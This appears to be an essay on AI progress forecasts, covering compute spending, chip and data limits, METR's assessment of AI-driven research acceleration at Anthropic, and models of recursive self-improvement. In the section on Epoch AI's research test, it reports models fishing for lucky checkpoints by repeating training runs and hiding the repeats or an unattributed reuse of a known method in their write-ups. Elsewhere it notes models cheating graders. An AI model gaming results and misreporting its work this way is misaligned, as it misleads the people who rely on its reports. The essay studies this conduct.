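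Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. TrendForce analysts, quoted in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, expect investment by nine large cloud companies to rise by 60% in 2027, after rising by 106% in 2026. If chips keep improving at their usual rate, that would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026, close to the current rate of growth. But in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, financial analysts expect almost no growth after 2027, with spending between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion every year until 2030. Such distant estimates deserve little weight, since even the four companies' own plans for 2026 grew from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October.

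Investors will eventually want their money back, so revenue matters too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion in less than eight months. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue have ever doubled it in a year.

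*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. The company also lost $13.5 billion on its operations last quarter. Insiders blamed a disappointing new model. Two flat months at one company show how quickly such growth can stop, but they are weak evidence about the industry, especially when Anthropic has just raised $81 billion by selling shares.

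The leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's total for a while by taking a larger share of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. If Google, Meta and xAI grow as fast, the companies will run out of room sooner.

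From then on, the leading companies can't grow faster than the industry. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power, investment would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Even if it only doubled each year, it would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

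### Chips, sites and electricity

Manufacturing capacity limits how many AI chips money can buy. Manufacturers make an AI chip by joining a processor to stacks of very fast memory, in a specialised process called packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became scarce instead. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

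Advanced processors are likely to be the next constraint. The four main American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor capacity in 2024 and 2025, and the rest went into products such as phones and PCs. AI companies can outbid phone makers for that capacity, but without new factories their use of it could grow at most about ninefold.

New factories and power stations take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that larger expansions of computing power have to begin further in advance.

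| What a company needs | Investment in computing | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, cutting-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

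Electricity hasn't stopped the expansion so far. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. According to Epoch AI, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of this year, and OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits.

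Companies have also built some sites faster than expected. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now estimates that Hyperion will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest AI data centre today. Chip factories are harder to build quickly, so they are more likely than electricity to limit growth around 2030.

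### Text, synthetic data and practice tasks

Human text is the input closest to running out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the high-quality supply later this decade. If training computation grows fivefold a year and developers follow the 2022 scaling law, they need about 2.2 times as much data each year, but the amount people write doesn't grow that fast. Once the text runs out, D stops growing in the formula, so B/Dᵝ stays constant however large the model becomes. Video and audio would help, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

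Models can produce unlimited text, but a model that trains on its own ordinary output tends to stop improving or get worse. The training text has to be better than what the model would normally write, and one way to get it is to use more computation on each problem. The model makes many attempts, an automatic check selects the correct ones, and the next model trains on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a similar way. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen, then trained the network on them. Where good checks exist, more computing power can mostly make up for a shortage of data.

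Reinforcement learning requires tasks for models to practise on, and companies now buy these in bulk. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI. A typical product is a *reinforcement-learning environment*, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and a program that grades the results. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Each task usually costs $200 to $2,000.

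The computation spent training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates a cost of $480 for a model to make 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay more for good tasks. It sells such tasks and so would benefit, but the conclusion seems correct because a badly designed task wastes the computation.

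AI companies can afford these sums. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for half a million tasks at $2,000 each. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

Task quality is harder to buy than quantity. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about models cheating the grader, which can take many rounds of revision to prevent. Tasks also need the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several developers wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. Suppliers can find experts to write tasks, but struggle to manage them and check their work as the numbers grow.

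So running out of human-written text probably won't stop progress in programming, mathematics or routine office work, but it could still matter for jobs like managing a hospital.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues made the most explicit projection, in November 2025. They assume that time horizons grow as a power of effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as the growth in computing power for experiments allows. It follows that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power:

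future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If computing power doubles half as often, so do time horizons. One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. In that projection, AI that succeeds half the time at software tasks lasting a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown starts.

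For the same reason, these delays shrink if AI is improving faster than they assumed. In their trend, time horizons doubled every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled every three to four months. Cotra reported a horizon of roughly twelve hours in early 2026. Reaching a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would take fewer than four more doublings, which is about 15 months at four months each. The month-long milestone would then arrive in 2027, before the slowdown begins. The faster doubling is also evidence against the model, because the growth of computing power hasn't sped up to match.

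Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of OpenAI's computing power and projected a trillion-dollar collection of chips around 2030. But its best guess was that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning an expansion and using it, which would delay this to around 2035. Investors would also want to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next.

In the extrapolation, OpenAI's computing budget grew 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. The argument about waiting times could still hold for the end of the decade, when companies would need new chip factories.

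If a slowdown comes around 2028 to 2030, it will hardly affect forecasts of superintelligence by 2027, since most of the chips involved already exist or are on order. It matters much more for forecasts of superintelligence in the 2030s. Computing power will grow unusually fast over the next few years, so if superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time, it will probably be less likely to arrive in any given later year. This is one reason many forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

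### Whether better algorithms could make up the difference

The usual reply is that algorithms are improving so fast that a shortage of chips won't matter much. Algorithmic efficiency may be growing much faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year. But that paper measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. A developer can reduce that compute by training a small model on a larger one's output, which doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best existing one.

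The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take at different rates of algorithmic progress, assuming hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 each year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Spending grows 2.5 times a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 times | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |

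The faster algorithms improve, the less a plateau in spending matters. But fast algorithmic progress doesn't fully offset the plateau, because algorithms were already improving while spending grew. To keep effective compute growing at the same pace on a flat budget, the yearly gain from algorithms would have to become 2.5 times as large, rising from 3x to 7.5x, for example, or from 10x to 25x.

The gains from algorithms may also depend on growth in computing power. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer with an older kind of network. At a very small scale, the transformer needed about a sixth as much computation for the same result. With thirty times as much computation, it needed only a twenty-sixth, and extending the curves to the scale of modern models gives a more than 20,000-fold advantage. That extension covers five orders of magnitude, so the estimate is little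 more than a guess. If the pattern is real, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale, and those gains would end if the scale stopped increasing.

Better data may let developers keep improving AI for some time with the chips they have. Epoch AI observes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that work best at large scale do. That fits Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than network design. Developers could write better practice tasks and filter their data more carefully. AI can already do some of that work, though it would still need computing power to test which changes help.

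## Is AI speeding up AI research, and would the speed-up compound?

If spending and chip supply level off around the end of the decade, AI progress can keep its pace only if researchers get more out of the same resources. AI may already be helping them do that. It is harder to tell whether the speed-up would compound, because a company can double its pace once without being able to double it again.

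### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It saw far more than outsiders usually do, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

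METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and thought the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is a combined benchmark index. A single test rarely stays useful for long, because weak models get almost everything wrong and strong ones get almost everything right. An index gets round this by putting many models and many tests on one scale. Typically it gives each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and predicts that the model's score on the test will be

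score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

The score of any one model is noisy. In Epoch AI's public index, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and the October version scored 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. That interval is about twice as wide as the gain over those four months, so only a long series of models can reveal a change of pace.

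Using Anthropic's own version of this index, METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

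Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices such as which models to count and how to treat the gaps between releases. A company that releases models more often can appear to improve faster, which is partly why Epoch AI fits its own trends in four different ways.

Saturated tests can also make the estimate unreliable. When a model already scores 97%, the formula treats one more percentage point as about the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%, so a few badly written questions could shift the estimate a good deal. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to saturation.

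When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration is presumably not real, or that other developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier Claude model, raised the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks. Nobody outside the companies can settle this, so a range of 1.4 to 2 seems safer than a single estimate of 1.9.

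### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the explanation, though it thought other factors had contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

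The reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR also says that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the disagreement.

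Bot Mutiny lists other reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

None of this suggests that Anthropic persuaded METR to exaggerate. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)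 judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

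She starts from effective compute. Suppose that training computation and better algorithms have contributed equally to its growth (measured in logarithms, so that the contributions add up). Training computation keeps growing as before and still supplies half a unit of progress a year. To bring the total from one unit to two, software has to supply one and a half units instead of half a unit, so software progress must triple. In general,

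software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ software's share of progress

If the share is two-thirds, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, but she widens it to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Next she allows for experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. Cotra uses the simplest standard formula, in which software progress is proportional to

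labour^w × experiment compute^(1 − w)

and she sets *w* at about one-half. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months of faster progress, the labour uplift at Anthropic must be around ten, though she calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve.

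Cotra compares an uplift of ten to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because teams waste time on coordination and duplicate work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this measure, *serial labour acceleration*, in almost the same way. An uplift of four means the company would be indifferent between having AI and having employees who do four hours of work in every hour, meetings included.

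The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The table shows the uplift needed before any allowance for harder ideas.

| Overall speed-up | Software's share of progress | Uplift if *w* = 0.7 | Uplift if *w* = 0.5 | Uplift if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One-half | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 2 | Two-thirds | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 1.4 | One-half | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.4 | Two-thirds | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

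With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, researchers might be only two or three times as fast as before, which is much easier to believe than ten times.

The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of experiments, which may be false. If half the time on every project is spent waiting for experiments to run, a labour uplift alone could at most have doubled software progress, not tripled it, so Anthropic must also have increased its experiment compute.

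### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli thinks that is largely what happened. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but not in the computation used for experiments. He thinks Anthropic would have been crazy not to give its researchers more chips, because when researchers suddenly become more productive, each extra experiment is better designed and easier to run.

He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. If experiment compute were twice its trend level, the model predicts an overall speed-up of 1.24 with no help from AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50% if Anthropic had increased experiment compute in proportion to the labour uplift.

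Under Greenblatt's weights, tripling software progress requires a labour uplift of 7.4 if experiment compute stays on trend. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, tripling both is enough.

Tadepalli's argument is convincing on the size of the uplift but less so on how much of it AI caused. If Anthropic ran the extra experiments because AI had made them worth running, the acceleration would not have happened without AI. Whether the acceleration comes from AI or from extra chips matters more for the future, because AI can keep getting better at research every few months, while a company can move only so many chips from other uses before it has to wait for new ones.

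He also checks whether large speed-ups are plausible by asking what a company would give up to keep them. In his calculation, if AI made every Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best models. The 98% figure follows if a group's speed grows only with the square root of its size, so a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. Tadepalli suspects Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

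OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, either answer implies a labour uplift of about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of that size speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%.

The survey probably understates the total uplift because it compares today's models with GPT-5.2, already a strong coding assistant, rather than with working without AI. It also covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be above 1.3, though not far above. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide for the baseline alone to explain. Anthropic's figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026)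 had already criticized an Anthropic survey for its small sample and questionable framing, and noted from its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become difficult to run. METR began one in August 2025 to measure how much faster developers worked with the latest AI tools. By February 2026, many developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI (METR, 2026). Those developers were probably the ones who benefited most from AI, so the measured speed-up would have been too low.

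Measures of output have their own problems. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. From that figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). His calculation assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic itself doubts, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

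According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's finding surprised even some of the people who model this professionally. Tadepalli gives another reason for doubt: Google DeepMind recently caught up on public benchmarks, although its internal models had seemed weaker than its rivals'. If AI help were now the main driver of progress, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled away. This is suggestive, but a company can also catch up by spending more or by fixing earlier mistakes.

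A moderate position fits most of this evidence. If overall progress is 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and compute for experiments has grown in step with labour, researchers need to be only about 1.6 to 3 times as fast as before to explain this. That is well above the speed-up the OpenAI survey implies and well below the figures from Anthropic's polls, but it would still be a very large change for a single year.

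### AI tested as a researcher

Two tests published in October measured AI's research ability directly, and they seem to contradict each other.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure research taste separately from programming skill. They wrote eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The tested model then decides what to try next. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and last up to 120 hours.

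Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, with the same coding assistant and the same limits but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard, and they define a model that reaches the same score with half the computing as having twice the taste.

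They tested 20 models, six times on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts is probably real but might be small. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

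If we look only at the quality of the final result and ignore how much computing each attempt used, the models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. This measure can diverge from the one that counts computing because scores in this kind of work tend to rise quickly and then flatten. A model that is slightly better than the expert may pass the expert's final score in half the time and then make little further progress. Taste as TasteVal measures it might therefore help a company repeat good human research with less computing long before it leads to much better research.

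In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test from Epoch AI, in which an AI has to carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the write-up. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training a model after pretraining, and gave each of them 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access. The results were judged against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method.

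On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5 achieved none. Sol's method also slowed down training. After correcting for that and excluding improvements that broke the rules, Owen and Bye put Sol's figure at 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A company would need people to check everything such a researcher produced.

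Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after some bad results. So coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

Several differences between the tests help explain the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, a reliable programmer, and monitors that enforce the rules, and it throws out any result that came from cheating. It also uses problems that give quick feedback and are easy to check. The models in Epoch AI's test lacked most of these advantages. They were also a little older than Opus 5.5, which matters when efficiency doubles every three months.

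The human standards differ too. TasteVal's experts had 40 hours of computing and had to accept whatever they found. Epoch AI chose a published success, the best of an unknown number of human attempts. Most human researchers given the same assignment would probably also fail to match it. Epoch AI also used only one invention, and the result might have been quite different with another.

Models also do worse than researchers at judging which projects are worth starting. On the *TASTE* test (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time with experienced researchers about which of two safety proposals was better. Another human would have agreed about 77% of the time, and random guessing would have matched 50% of the time.

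The tests suggest that AI greatly extends what a good researcher can do but can't yet replace one. METR's account of work inside Anthropic is similar. But the amount of work AI can do with little supervision is growing quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

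### When a speed-up compounds

The pace of progress can double without an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term *self-sustaining acceleration* only for the case where AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. Anthropic's staff and computing were both growing during its acceleration, so it doesn't show that AI alone is enough.

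A simple equation shows what the condition requires. Let *A* be the quality of a company's algorithms, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. That speeds up progress by an amount that depends on *λ* (lambda), the returns to extra research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. Meanwhile, better algorithms are harder to improve further, by an amount that depends on *β* (beta). The two effects combine into

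growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is greater, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.3, so every tenfold improvement in the algorithms roughly doubles the pace of research (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

If labour and experiment compute each have half the weight, as Cotra supposes, only the labour half can grow, because the number of chips is fixed. The returns to effort then fall from 1 to 0.5, which is below 0.7. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(−0.2), so every tenfold improvement cuts the growth rate by 37%.

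The table follows both cases from a starting pace of threefold improvement a year. At a constant pace, each row would take 2.1 years.

| Improvement in algorithms | Time if only labour matters | Time if experiment compute has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| From 10 to 100 | 0.8 years | 4.2 years |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 0.4 years | 6.7 years |

In the labour-only case, the times shrink so fast that the equation gives infinitely good algorithms after about three years. Some limit would stop this first, but by then the algorithms might be thousands of times better. In the other case, the acceleration never starts, even though AI does all the research in both cases.

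The assumption that experiment compute is fixed may be too strict. If a company keeps buying chips, progress settles at a rate that depends on how fast its computing grows, rather than dying out. Better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can test more ideas on the same chips. Better taste means fewer wasted experiments, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a multiplier on experiment compute. When they put TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance that improvements in taste alone would sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it relies on a trend less than a year old.

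### What the published estimates imply

Chan and colleagues review the evidence on these parameters. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They use a single number, *r*, equal to λ/β in the notation above. Progress accelerates after full automation if *r* is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The example with λ = 1 and β = 0.7 has an *r* of 1.4, which is within that range.

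Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

But if experiment compute has half the weight and doesn't grow, r is halved, and the whole range falls below 1. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour gives 0.66 to 1.05, which is only slightly higher. The main uncertainty in the published estimates is therefore whether compute limits the search for new ideas, more than how fast ideas get harder to find.

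Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale. The transformer's advantage, for example, appeared to grow enormously with size. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this.

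Full automation is also a hard condition to meet. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI helps research. More efficient AI does the same tasks more cheaply, as if the company had hired more automated researchers. More capable AI does tasks that AI couldn't do before. Efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks that only people can do end up taking nearly all the time. The loop therefore has to keep producing new abilities, and Epoch AI's test suggests these may arrive more slowly than benchmark scores imply.

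Some stages of research also take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are, human or AI. A company can improve an existing model in the meantime, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much improvement is possible this way. They think AI's contribution is still below the level needed for an explosion but is probably approaching it.

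Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This mildly supports the view that the speed-up will compound, but Anthropic redacted the details. A year is also a short time to look ahead. In the equation, researchers speed up while AI is still taking over the work, whether the loop will eventually fade or explode, so the two can look the same during that period.

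Even a speed-up that fades could bring superintelligence noticeably closer. Suppose that AI suddenly makes research labour ten times as productive, experiment compute has half the weight and doesn't grow, and β is 0.7. The pace of algorithmic progress jumps to about 3.2 times its old level and then declines. By the time it returns to its old level, the algorithms are about 300 times better. That takes about three years, instead of the little over five it would have taken at a steady threefold improvement each year.

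## Does skill on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace applies only to well-specified tasks. Much of what a superintelligence has to do better than people, such as running a hospital or deciding which research is worth starting, isn't well specified.

People who expect superintelligence before 2030 think that skill at programming and mathematics will carry over to the rest of AI research, and that automated researchers will then master everything else. Erdil doubts that skills transfer so easily. Someone who agrees with him can accept the AI proofs published in 2026 and still expect superintelligence in the 2040s.

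### Why checkable tasks come first

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the scores have to be easy to produce and accurate. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100. The grader accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, because they share a flaw it can't detect. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 flawed ones. Training treats them all alike, so it reinforces flawed answers about five times as often as correct ones.

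The problem is worst on the hardest tasks, where correct answers are rare. If the model were right half the time, the same grader would accept only one wrong answer for every 20 correct ones. A good proof checker accepts almost no wrong answers, so a model can learn from it even when it rarely succeeds.

Progress has sped up roughly where this would predict. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other work may not have seen the same speed-up. It didn't find a similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools. A computer can mark those problems too, so progress may speed up only on checkable tasks that companies also train on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

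### Rewards for open-ended work

The cheapest substitute for an automatic check is another model that reads each answer and scores it. This works best when an answer is easier to judge than to produce, as is often true of a summary or a simple business letter. But a model trained on millions of these scores will learn to produce whatever the grader overrates, such as length or a confident tone. The grader's random mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, but its consistent ones don't. The grader also has to be capable enough to judge the work, which is a problem if the aim is to train a model better than any existing one.

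Developers can make grading easier with a written marking scheme. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and the grading model checks each item separately. For a plan to reorganise a hospital, the list might include staffing at night, the cost of moving equipment and what happens if the plan fails. A model can learn to mention all of these without producing a good plan. The expert also has to write the list in advance, so a brilliant idea that the expert didn't anticipate may get no marks.

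Measuring real outcomes avoids both problems, because a hospital that treats its patients better has improved, regardless of what anyone thinks of the plan. But outcomes are slow and depend heavily on luck. It takes about 400 trials to distinguish a method that works 55% of the time from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. A model can make 400 attempts at a proof in an afternoon, whereas 400 hospital reorganisations would take a year or more even if they all ran at once. Companies can also be tempted to use quicker measures, such as patient satisfaction after a week, which a model could raise without making anyone healthier.

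Genewein and colleagues think that models might overcome a shortage of data fairly smoothly by learning from their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. That seems likely for office software, which developers can copy, and much less likely for hospitals.

Training on checkable tasks may reduce the need for new rewards if it teaches general habits, such as planning, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. The mathematics AI systems did in 2026 is the best evidence of how much such training can teach.

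### Proofs and calculations in 2026

In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time solved a fairly famous open problem in mathematics. Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians use it to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

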